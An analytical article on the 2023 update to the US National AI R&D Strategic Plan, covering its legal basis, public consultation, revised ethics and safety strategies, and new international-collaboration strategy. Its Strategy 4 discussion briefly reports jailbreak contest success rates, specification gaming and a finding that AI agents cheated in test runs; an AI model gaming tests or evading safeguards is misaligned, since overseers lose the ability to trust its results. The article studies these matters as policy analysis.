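# The 2023 Update to the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

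## What the plan is and how the earlier strategies were reviewed

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out what AI research US government agencies should support. The Obama administration published the first version in 2016, and the Trump administration revised it in 2019. The National Science and Technology Council published the third version, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), under President Biden on 23 May 2023. Its nine strategies cover areas such as basic research on machine learning, ethics, safety, shared data, technical standards and the training of researchers.

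The Select Committee on AI issued the 2023 update. The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. Arati Prabhakar chaired the committee as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Senior officials from the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy served as rotating co-chairs. An interagency team of 27 people drafted the update. Ten of them came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which four months earlier had published the AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The team list includes no one from OSTP.

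The plan only sets priorities. It does not regulate anyone or appropriate money, which Congress does after the president sends it a budget request. The committee left regulation and governance to "other federal documents", citing as examples the nonbinding AI Risk Management Framework and the equally nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint, a White House paper from October 2022, lists five protections for people affected by automated systems.

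### What the law requires

Until 2021 the plan was a choice of the executive branch. The National AI Initiative Act, in force since 1 January 2021, turned it into a duty. Under the provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, an interagency committee had two years from that date to develop a strategic plan for AI and must update it at least every three years. The plan has to establish "goals, priorities, and metrics" for how agencies will do seven things:

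- choose the areas of AI research that need federal leadership and investment;
- support long-term funding for interdisciplinary work;
- support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias and other societal issues;
- provide curated, secure and privacy-protected data sets;
- provide computing, networking and data facilities;
- support education and workforce training;
- support the network of federally funded AI research institutes.

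Readers can judge any revision of the plan against this fixed list. The list includes research on ethics and safety, so an administration cannot drop that research from the plan without departing from the statute, although the statute does not specify how much there should be. The list does not include international collaboration, the subject of the new Strategy 9.

The same provisions require the committee to consider the views of academic, state, industry and "other appropriate groups". They also create an outside advisory committee, whose duties include advising whether the plan helps to maintain US leadership and whether the wider federal AI initiative deals adequately with ethical and safety issues. Separately, the interagency committee proposes a coordinated AI budget each year, which is the main way a priority in the plan could get funded.

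The two-year deadline expired on 1 January 2023, so the 2023 update was nearly five months late. Officials had expected it earlier. *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology and Uses that Can Benefit Us* (Parker and Richardson, 2022), a post by two OSTP officials, referred to a "Congressionally mandated 2022 Strategic Plan". Counted from the actual release, the three-year interval ended in May 2026. A year before that, the second Trump administration was already inviting ideas for a rewrite through the *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing and networking.

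### From seven strategies to nine

The 2016 plan had seven strategies. NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) asked the public whether the plan needed revision and, if so, how to improve it. NITRD took comments from 26 September to 26 October 2018. The June 2019 version kept the seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and the private sector. The 2023 update kept those eight and added a ninth. Comparing it directly with the 2016 plan would wrongly credit the Biden administration with the eighth strategy, which the Trump administration added.

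The table compares the 2023 strategy titles with the 2019 titles, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) reproduces. It also gives the number of lines of effort, the plan's name for the groups of research priorities within a strategy.

| No. | Strategy in the 2023 update | Title compared with 2019 | Lines of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research | Reworded: "fundamental and responsible" added | 10 |
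| 2 | Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | Kept | 5 |
| 3 | Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | Kept | 4 |
| 4 | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Kept | 2 |
| 5 | Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | Kept | 4 |
| 6 | Measure and evaluate AI systems through standards and benchmarks | Reworded: "systems" for "technologies" | 5 |
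| 7 | Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | Kept | 10 |
| 8 | Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | Kept | 3 |
| 9 | Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | New | 4 |

The 2023 update keeps the titles of Strategies 3 and 4 but rewrites much of the text under them. It gives no funding amounts for its lines of effort, so they don't indicate spending levels.

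### The 2022 consultation

OSTP opened the review on 2 February 2022 with a request for information, a public notice inviting written comments before an agency acts. Responses were due by 4 March and limited to ten pages. In *OSTP Seeks Input to Inform Update to AI R&D Strategic Plan*, Edwards (2022) quoted Lynne Parker, then director of the National AI Initiative Office within OSTP, who said regular updates were needed because AI moves so quickly that a research strategy only a few years old can be out of date. NITRD's *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022) advertised two online sessions, on 23 and 25 February, at which each speaker would have three minutes. The organisers particularly hoped to reach groups "too often left out of the conversation".

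Researchers, professional societies, civil society organisations and individuals submitted more than 60 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council, many reaffirmed the approach of the earlier plans, and a majority mentioned ethical, legal and societal implications (Strategy 3) or safety and security (Strategy 4). The council interpreted this as a sign of "heightened priority" for safe, transparent and equitable AI across academia, industry and the public.

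That reading should be discounted somewhat, because people tend to write about what an agency asks them to, and OSTP had asked for comments on such matters. The American Economic Association's *national artificial intelligence strategic invites update* (2022) reproduces most of the request, which covered unequal treatment of demographic groups, privacy and civil liberties, bias, and equity in communities that technology has served poorly. The council also reported a single majority for ethics and safety together, without a count for either, so its summary doesn't show how many respondents cared about safety in particular.

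Alongside the comments, the administration and the agencies evaluated the 2019 version themselves. The 2023 update reports the result in one sentence, which states that the 2019 strategies "were broadly determined to be valid going forward". The introduction gives no criteria for validity and no results for individual strategies. OSTP had also invited comments on how agencies had implemented the existing aims, but the introduction's summary of the responses does not mention implementation. The strategies are so broad that a finding of validity was arguably close to inevitable. It is hard to think of evidence that would have shown "ensure the safety and security of AI systems" to be a mistaken aim. A harder test would have been whether federal research had made progress on it since 2019.

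### What respondents asked for

Four of the roughly 60 letters, a small sample, suggest that requests to add a research topic fared better than requests to restrain research.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *Response to Request for Information* (2022) is the letter with the clearest influence on the final text, in this case on how research is reviewed before funding. In it, four scholars from Princeton, Microsoft Research and Cornell argued that university ethics boards protect the people whose data go into a study but overlook the people on whom others later use the results. They gave the example of face recognition that detects ethnic minorities. A team could obtain consent, guard its data and satisfy its ethics board, and still produce a tool for surveilling whole populations. The scholars wanted government to weigh such effects when it funds research, and to steer researchers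 "away from research questions that pose obvious risks of downstream harm" without clear benefits. Strategy 3 of the 2023 update repeats this phrase almost word for word, without "obvious", in a passage on review boards for AI research.

However, the scholars had asked for a mechanism in the plan itself, and the final passage mentions review boards only as an idea that "could be explored". They had also warned that differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to protect the individuals in a data set, does not stop intrusive uses of the finished model. Strategy 3 still presents the technique as a remedy for privacy concerns without mentioning this limit.

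Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, made fifteen recommendations in its *RFI Response* (2022). The first was to be cautious about the "general purpose" and "human-like" AI that the 2019 version had named as research goals. CSET wanted alignment, which means making a system behave as its designers intend, to be a "strong prerequisite" for any project with a realistic chance of producing such AI. The 2023 update did not make alignment a prerequisite. Its Strategy 1 still aims "toward the vision of general-purpose AI systems" and calls for designing safeguards into them.

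The 2023 update includes three of the narrower subjects CSET asked for: large language models, research on weaknesses in the software tools that most AI developers share, and work on helping users judge how far to trust a system. Other respondents or the drafters themselves may have put them there. CSET also proposed its own ninth strategy, on transparency, with a public database of federal AI grants, but the committee chose international collaboration instead.

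The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies extreme risks, endorsed all eight strategies but proposed changes to seven of them. Its letter presumably counts as one that "reaffirmed" the plan, so letters described that way may still have called for many changes. On safety, the institute argued that harm from AI would become more frequent as use spread and more severe as the uses became more important, so research had to prepare for systems more capable than those of the day. Strategy 4 does contain a short paragraph on long-term risks, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence. But the 2019 version already covered the alignment of AI systems, as CSET's letter confirms, so the paragraph is weak evidence that the institute influenced the update. The institute also suggested bringing rivals such as China into international forums where appropriate. The plan is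 more cautious about this, and under Strategy 9 agencies should weigh the benefits and risks of talking to adversaries and competitors.

Civil liberties advocates wanted the most and got the least. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) pointed out that five of the eight strategies promoted the development of AI, while Strategies 3 and 4 lacked concrete steps to protect the public from it. EPIC asked for:

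- bans on systems that pose unjustifiable risks or facilitate mass profiling;
- public inventories of the automated decision systems that agencies use;
- impact assessments for commercial tools in hiring, credit and criminal justice;
- redress for people whom AI systems unfairly harm.

Most of this was outside the scope of a research plan, and the committee set it aside by leaving regulation to other documents. EPIC's call for benchmarks was within scope, because the statute requires metrics. The metrics in the 2023 update count things such as spending, fellowships and data sets, and none of them measures whether the public is safer. EPIC also wanted Strategy 8 to allow partnerships with companies only where they met a demonstrated need in a way consistent with civil rights, or improved oversight, but the strategy's title still ends with "accelerate advances in AI".

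### Comments from before ChatGPT

The committee collected comments too early for them to address ChatGPT or GPT-4. The comment period closed on 4 March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Yet the 2023 update mentions GPT-4 by name and contains research priorities on generative AI under several strategies. These priorities include reducing fabricated answers, limiting harmful and biased outputs, and studying the effects on workplaces.

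The drafters must have added at least the GPT-4 passage after the consultation. The endnotes cite some web pages accessed on 27 March and 18 April 2023, which confirms that drafting continued that spring. Updating the text was better than ignoring the year's main development, but the public had no formal opportunity to comment on that part of the plan before its release.

Large language models were already known in March 2022. CSET asked for the plan to include them, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned about the spread of general-purpose systems across many sectors. But no respondent had yet seen the general public use them on the scale that followed ChatGPT. CSET's letter accepted the 2019 version's estimate that human-level systems were probably decades away, and respondents might have ranked safety research differently a year later. The consultation is therefore reasonable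 evidence that the eight headings had support in early 2022, but poor evidence of support for the generative AI priorities under them.

### A second request on the day of release

Inside Tech Media (2023) reported that the White House announced the 2023 update and a new request for public input on the same day. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained 29 questions, with a deadline of 7 July, and was to inform a broader National AI Strategy. The questions covered rights and safety, civil rights, democracy, jobs and public services. Several dealt with large language models or generative AI, and one raised the possibility of mandatory oversight, perhaps modeled on licensing in other industries, although the strategic plan had set regulation aside.

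The new request did not fill the gap in the first consultation. OSTP noted that the new questions covered AI research and development less completely because it had recently asked about that subject. It had done so in the first consultation, before ChatGPT was released.

Rights groups used the opportunity to press for rules on AI. Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023), from a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, called on the government to apply the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights across federal agencies and to ban AI where the harms are too great. A year earlier, EPIC had wanted the research plan to include similar bans. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organisations, viewed the 2023 update more favourably, counting it among the efforts that formed "a strong basis" for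 a strategy centred on equity and civil rights.

No document called the National AI Strategy appears to have followed. In October 2023, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that covered many of the same topics, but it is unclear how much the comments influenced it.

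## Rewriting the strategies on ethics and safety

In the 2023 update, the National Science and Technology Council kept the titles of Strategies 3 and 4 but little of their earlier wording. The previous revision, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), reprinted the 2016 text of both strategies almost unchanged, with a page or two of new material in front of each. The 2023 update merges old and new material into one text, so readers have to compare it with the 2019 version and with NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of 2016 to find out what was dropped.

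The two earlier versions had the same eight headings under these strategies. The table shows what became of each.

| Heading in 2016 and 2019 | Strategy | Fate in the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Improving fairness, transparency, and accountability by design | 3 | Kept in substance, with social science added |
| Building ethical AI | 3 | Mostly cut |
| Designing architectures for ethical AI | 3 | Cut |
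| Improving explainability and transparency | 4 | Moved mostly to Strategy 3 |
| Building trust | 4 | Moved mostly to Strategy 2 |
| Enhancing verification and validation | 4 | Kept within "Building Safe AI" |
| Securing against attacks | 4 | Expanded into "Securing AI" |
| Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment | 4 | Heading and research directions cut; one paragraph on risks instead |

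Strategy 4 shrank from four pages in 2019 to two in 2023, while Strategy 3 stayed at four. The page counts overstate the cut somewhat, because the 2019 pages included sidebars on recent agency programs, such as a Defense Department project on making AI resist deception. Readers could learn from those sidebars which agency was doing what, but the 2023 update names no agency's research program under either strategy.

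### Strategy 3: from ethical machines to human institutions

The 2016 plan treated ethics largely as something to build into a machine. It called for autonomous AI agents to follow the norms people expect of each other, and proposed research to bring this about. Its ideas included training systems on moral dilemmas labelled with the preferred outcome, and pairing the working system with a separate monitor that would assess whether its actions were ethical and legal. The 2023 update contains neither idea. Its Strategy 3 is mostly about the people and organisations that build, use and govern AI, and it relies on social science as much as on engineering.

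The change makes sense for harms such as biased hiring software, where much depends on how an organisation uses the system. It makes less sense for agents that work with little supervision, because the older question of how a machine should weigh conflicting principles has become more practical for them.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights supplied the new aims. Its five protections are:

- safe and effective systems;
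- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- human alternatives, consideration and fallback (broadly, access to a person instead of the machine).

Strategy 3 recasts the Blueprint's principles as "design objectives, system properties, or requirements" that researchers can work on. Under the Blueprint, for example, people dealing with an automated system should receive notice and explanation. As a design objective, this becomes two research problems. Engineers have to find out why a model produced a given output, which is hard for deep learning systems, and someone then has to explain the reason in terms the user can understand. The 2023 plan treats the second problem as one of communication, citing research that people overestimate how well others understand them. The 2016 plan had simply called for systems able to explain their own results.

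The plan similarly turns data privacy into research on techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. It turns protection against discrimination into research on tools that find harmful bias in training data. For human alternatives, however, Strategy 3 includes no research on how a person could opt out of an automated decision or reach a human being, although Strategy 2 includes a warning that keeping a "human in the loop" is not always an effective way to catch errors.

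A right implies that someone owes something to the person who holds it, and that duty is lost when the right becomes a research problem. A design objective only describes a property that a good system would have, so agencies can fund research on explanations for years without any company having to give one. The plan left the duties to the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, which are nonbinding and so imposed none.

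The framework has a smaller role than the Blueprint. Strategy 3 cites it for a way of sorting risks by timing, likelihood, scope and severity, and Strategy 4 uses "safety" and "security" in ways consistent with it. Both strategies treat it as guidance for researchers. The plan sets no rules, but it does include research on how to govern AI.

Strategy 3 has four lines of effort. The line on fundamental research covers designing for several values at once, since a gain in privacy, for instance, can reduce fairness. It also covers metrics for bias and accountability, and ways to reduce harmful output from language models. The line on social and ethical risks covers governance, public participation and teaching. Another covers using AI to address social problems, including bias in existing practice. According to an endnote there, a biased system may still do better than the human decision makers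 it would replace. The plan also warns against "technology solutionism", meaning the use of technical fixes for problems that do not suit them. The line on broader impacts covers jobs, workplace safety, deepfakes and how AI and society change each other.

The most concrete proposal is the review board for AI research, which scholars from Princeton and elsewhere had urged in their 2022 response. The National Science and Technology Council suggested the name "Ethics, Scientific Integrity, and Society Review Board" and looked to medicine for a model. It also suggested that drug trials and the monitoring of medical devices might offer lessons for AI governance. The drafters saw a particular need for oversight in AI because its ideas reach the public unusually fast, which is a good argument for reviewing research before anyone has built a product on it. But medical review boards matter because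 researchers generally need their approval before starting. Strategy 3 does not give the proposed boards that power, and it leaves open who would sit on them and whether they would cover work that companies pay for themselves.

### When definitions of bias conflict

Strategy 3 also includes a new warning that some well-known mathematical definitions of bias lead to conflicting recommendations, which can be shown with simple arithmetic.

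Suppose a court uses a test to flag people who are likely to be arrested again, and applies it to two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people will be rearrested, compared with 200 in group B. In both groups, the test flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested, and 80% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
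| Of these, people the test flags | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| Share of them with a wrong flag | 20% | 5% |

People in group A who will not be rearrested are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such people in group B. The gap follows from the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that will be rearrested. Closing it would make flags more reliable for group A than for group B. If the court kept the 80% catch rate but wrongly flagged only 5% of the people in group A who will not be rearrested, it would make 25 wrong flags in that group. Then 400 of the 425 flags in group A would be right, or 94%, against 80% in group B.

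*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), which the plan cites in an endnote, proved a related result for tests that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The paper sets three conditions for fairness. In each group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive should match that score. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even approximate versions of the conditions require something close to one of those two cases. The result applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement.

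The dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in US criminal justice, followed this pattern, and both sides could be right. Critics argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally accurate as probabilities for both groups.

Further research will therefore not find a definition of fairness that meets every reasonable demand. Someone has to decide which error matters more in a given use, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend a choice. The 2023 update calls for "sociotechnical mechanisms" to resolve such conflicts but does not say who should choose. It still improves on the 2019 version, which came out almost three years after the proof and only called for study of how far fairness could be designed into a system.

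### Strategy 4: how much testing is enough

Strategy 4 takes its definitions of safety and security from a 2021 workshop of the National Academies. Safety means "mitigating against a system producing new harm", and security means monitoring a system's integrity. The definition of safety is broad enough to cover both a car crash and a biased loan decision. The definition of security is oddly narrow, since monitoring is only one way to protect a system, and the strategy covers much more than monitoring.

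The first of two lines of effort, "Building Safe AI," covers testing methods that scale to large models and tools that would let outside researchers examine those models. It also covers systems in which AI is one component among many, because parts that are safe alone can interact badly. The second, "Securing AI," covers attacks such as corrupted training data, inputs altered to mislead a model, and model inversion, which extracts private information from a model. Unlike the 2019 text, it also covers the risk that attackers could tamper with the few software tools most AI developers depend on.

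The 2019 plan warned that the phrase "safety by design" might suggest that safety was a matter for designers alone. The 2023 update adopted the phrase, though it too said that safety matters at every stage of a system's life. The 2019 plan also called for methods for the "containment" of AI, which the 2023 update changed to "monitoring" in the matching sentence. Monitoring a system doesn't limit what it can do if it misbehaves, as containment does, so if the change was deliberate, it made the goal less ambitious.

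The 2023 Update's "fundamental" question is how much testing is sufficient before deploying systems that nobody can fully explain, or that can respond differently to the same input.

Part of this question falls outside research. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision for a public authority, and compares it with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which experts reached after decades of deliberation. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, had no comparable standard in early 2025. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

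Once someone has set an acceptable failure rate, a tester can calculate how many tests are needed. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 uses, a system that fails at exactly that rate has a (1 − 0.0001)^*n* chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. This chance falls below 5% at 29,956 trials, so about 30,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Meeting aviation's limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

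Even good systems will often fail such a test. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses has half the failure rate that the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Using the approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a tester would need roughly 77,000 trials to estimate the system's failure rate with a margin of error no wider than the gap between that rate and the limit of 1 in 10,000.

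The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the system's actual use. Attackers deliberately violate the second assumption. If one prompt in 10,000 defeats a model's safeguards, ordinary users will seldom come across it, but an attacker will look for it and, after finding it, can reuse and share it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a contest from November 2026 in which people tried to break models' safeguards. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, which is thirty times the limit in the example, and in 11.4% against the least resistant.

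The same assumption also fails, without anyone intending it, when conditions change after testing. A company may give its model new tools, or people may start using it for other tasks or in other languages. Thirty thousand successes under the old conditions do not guarantee anything under the new ones. The 2016 plan listed such difficulties, noting that a system may face conditions its designers never considered, and that one which learns after deployment may become hard to predict. The 2023 plan omits this list, although the list helps explain why the plan's central question is so hard.

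Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) have since made some progress on the question in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. A developer can check the bound after every trial and stop testing once it is low enough, whereas repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler alternatives.

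The basic method assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. Li and colleagues extended it to cases where the two differ in a known way, but a developer rarely knows what an attacker will try. The bound also covers only how likely a new failure is, not how much harm it would do.

The 2023 update also includes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. Such a proof doesn't depend on sampling and can cover every input, including an attacker's. But researchers can prove only what they can state precisely, and nobody has a precise statement of "causes no harm".

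### The paragraph on long-term risk

"Building Safe AI" ends with a three-sentence paragraph on long-term risks. It lists the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, the danger that AI as broadly capable as people could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It also lists large-scale harm from the spread of AI into every part of life, and specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its measured goal without doing the intended task. The drafters added that these risks are hard to quantify and need more research. They did not describe that research or cite a source for the paragraph, although the document has more than 120 endnotes.

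The 2016 plan gave the subject its own heading, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Under it were four research directions for AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software:

- self-monitoring, to check that a system still behaves as its designers intended;
- confinement, to prevent a system's release while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, by which a system infers what its users want;
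- value frameworks that provably withstand a system's changes to itself.

The 2019 version repeats this passage word for word. The 2023 update's paragraph on long-term safety is almost the same length, at about 90 words, but has more about the dangers and less about what researchers should do.

Specification gaming was not an entirely new subject either. The 2016 plan listed "goal misspecification", a mismatch between the goals programmers write down and the goals they intend, among the challenges AI systems already faced. The 2023 plan put specification gaming among the long-term risks, which now looks like a mistake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's December 2026 finding that agents cheated in 0.8% of test runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

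The paragraph is arguably official recognition of existential risk, since a committee of federal agencies stated that the risk remains and needs research. An official could cite that statement to support a grant. The 2016 and 2019 versions of Strategy 4 did not use the word "existential". The new paragraph is also broader, because it covers general intelligence that arises through self-modifying AI "or other means", while the old research directions covered only systems that modify themselves.

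But the paragraph can also be read as a brief mention that committed no one to anything. It has no line of effort of its own and sets no research question. Elsewhere in the strategy, the closest thing to a research direction on alignment is a call for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment", listed among the open problems in security.

The less generous reading fits better, because the plan is meant to direct research. In 2019, an agency that wanted to fund work on long-term safety could choose from four topics in the plan. The 2023 update stated the problem more strongly, but an agency using it had to come up with the topics itself.

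## Adding a strategy on international collaboration

Neither of the earlier plans had a strategy on working with other countries. The 2019 version listed "international allies" last among possible partners for federal agencies, after universities and companies. The 2023 update gives the subject about four pages, twice as many as it gives to safety and security.

The National Science and Technology Council added the strategy mainly because AI research had spread. It noted that the yearly number of AI publications doubled between 2010 and 2020, and that the research increasingly came from different parts of the world. The United States still spent more on research than any other country, but competitors were trying to overtake it, and no country led in every area of science. The council concluded that the US could stay a "central hub" of AI research only by joining international programmes,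 recruiting foreign talent, sharing data securely and agreeing on common standards.

This is a good argument for collaboration, since a country has more to learn from abroad when more of the work happens there. It is a weaker argument about leadership, because a count of papers doesn't show where people build the most capable systems, and Strategy 9 has no figures on that.

### Existing arrangements and new proposals

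Strategy 9 has four lines of effort:

- A global culture of trustworthy AI, which means research with like-minded countries and US leadership in bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition of "trustworthy" comes from an order that President Trump signed in December 2020, to which the drafters added "advancing equity".
- Global systems, standards and frameworks, including shared metrics, test methods and rules for moving data across borders.
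- The exchange of ideas and expertise, through fellowships, internships and prize competitions.
- AI for global benefit, which covers research on problems such as disease, natural disasters and food production, and on countering harmful uses of AI.

The plan's main examples all predate it, as the table shows.

| Example | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | 2022 | Jointly funded research, including on equitable and trustworthy AI |
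| Arrangement with the European Commission | January 2023 | AI research in five areas: weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electric grids and agriculture |
| US-UK declaration on AI research | September 2020 | A shared vision and closer research ties |
| Standards contact groups of the Quad (the US, India, Australia and Japan) | September 2021 | Technical standards, with one group for advanced communications and AI |
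| Grand Challenges on Democracy-Affirming Technologies | December 2021 | Prize competitions, including a US-UK one on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing them |

Strategy 9 therefore mostly gathered existing work under one heading. The interest in working with allies also predated President Biden, since the first Trump administration had signed the declaration with Britain.

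The new proposals are tentative. The council suggested joint research and computing facilities, AI tracks within exchange programmes such as Fulbright, and short staff exchanges with other countries. It pointed to a US scheme for such exchanges that lets federal agencies swap staff with universities and state governments. It also recommended "investigating and optimizing the potential of joint solicitations", in which funders in two countries issue a single call for research proposals.

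Joint solicitations are probably the most useful of these ideas, because without one, an American team and its foreign partner may have to win two separate competitions. If each competition funds a quarter of its applicants and the decisions are independent, the project has a one in sixteen chance of getting both grants. The true odds are better because good proposals tend to do well in both, but a single decision still helps. The idea was not entirely new, since the Australian agreement already provided joint funding.

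### Open exchange and restricted access

Strategy 9 has two aims that can conflict. Much of it is about letting ideas, people and data move between countries. But the passage on AI for global benefit also calls for partnerships with allies to stop competitors and adversaries from acquiring advanced AI tools that matter to US national security.

A government can pursue both aims at once by sharing with allies and withholding from adversaries. This works better for things a government can control, such as chip shipments, than for research, because scientists usually publish their results. An adversary can read a paper by an American and Australian team as easily as an ally can. The council did not say which joint projects should stay unpublished.

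Many potential partners are also neither allies nor adversaries. For example, a US agency might consider a flood-forecasting project with a university in an authoritarian country. Better forecasts could save lives, and natural disasters are among the problems the plan wants AI to address. But the project's methods for analysing satellite images might also help that country's army or police.

Under the plan, the agency should evaluate the risks of a project when the partner's country may not share "democratic values" or respect human rights. It should be similarly cautious in talks with adversaries and competitors. It should also keep the work in line with Strategy 3, on ethics, and have rigorous rules for data, privacy and intellectual property. The strategy does not list the countries, set a limit on acceptable risk or specify who makes the final decision. An official could use the same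 paragraph to justify approving or rejecting a project. Export controls and other laws would still apply, but they would not determine whether a lawful project was a good idea.

A year later, Congress considered a bill with a firmer rule on international partnerships, but it never became law. According to AGORA's *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill would have provided $20 million a year for research partnerships between US and foreign cities. It would have excluded national security research and prohibited partnerships with cities in "countries of concern."

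A list of banned countries is easier to apply, but it can block harmless work. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) lists, under Strategy 9, the US patent office's work in a forum with its counterparts from China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In June 2023 the five offices finished comparing how they examine AI inventions. A strict ban on working with China would have ruled this out, although patent offices have good reasons to understand each other's procedures.

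Trust can also depend on what is being shared, as the case of Singapore shows. Experts from Singapore, the US and the UK helped lead an international test of an AI model in 2024. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) named Singapore as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk that advanced chips would be diverted. The US government can reasonably treat Singapore as both a good partner for testing and a risky destination for chips. Strategy 9 would have been more useful if it had sorted projects by subject and by what the partner would gain, and relied less on the partner's values.

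### What agencies did next

In the July 2024 progress report, 12 of 21 agencies listed work under Strategy 9, which was then 14 months old. Several entries predated the strategy, so they were not responses to it. They include the Australian agreement, the privacy competition and an October 2022 workshop with South Korea's weather agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs even listed interest from the Australian Army and the Canadian Parliament in one of its training programmes.

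Some of the work was new. The National Science Foundation set up a scheme with Italy's research ministry in which one agency leads on joint proposals, similar to the joint solicitations the council had suggested. The Department of Homeland Security arranged quarterly meetings with Sweden for 2024 on research into protecting critical infrastructure. The Federal Highway Administration joined six countries in funding a project on AI in transport. The report does not show whether Strategy 9 prompted any of these.

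The Global AI Research Agenda, a US government document on AI research abroad, looks at first like a direct result of the new strategy. AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024) said the agenda and a companion guide to AI in global development aim for a "holistic and coordinated approach" that benefits everyone. Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented the agenda in September 2024 and said it set out principles, priorities and practices for research with international partners, according to a State Department transcript.

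The agenda's subject closely matches Strategy 9, but Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, required the agenda. The State Department would have had to produce it even without Strategy 9. Strategy 9 may have influenced the agenda's content, but a reference to the strategy there would not show that it caused the agenda to be written.

The international network of AI safety institutes has even less connection to the plan. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) traces the network to a statement that governments agreed at a summit in Seoul six months earlier. Neither the *Mission Statement* nor the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet mentions Strategy 9. The fact sheet attributes the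 network's approach to assessing risk to international agreements, including some reached through the OECD and the G7.

Still, the network did much of what the council had wanted from research on shared metrics and test methods. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for general knowledge, fabricated answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Without common standards, two governments could therefore disagree about the same model only because they had tested it differently.

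The network also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including how to detect it and prevent abusive images. The United States contributed $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for research, training and the use of AI in partner countries. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of this money probably did not reach researchers.

The network continued after the change of president. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain became its coordinator, while the United States remained a member. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members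 met again in Seoul in 2026 and finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guidance builds on a publication by the US standards institute, so American work still shapes the shared methods.

### The turn towards exports

Since 2025, US policy on AI abroad has focused more on selling American technology than on doing research with other countries. The clearest case is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications, so a foreign buyer can get a whole AI system from American-led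 suppliers.

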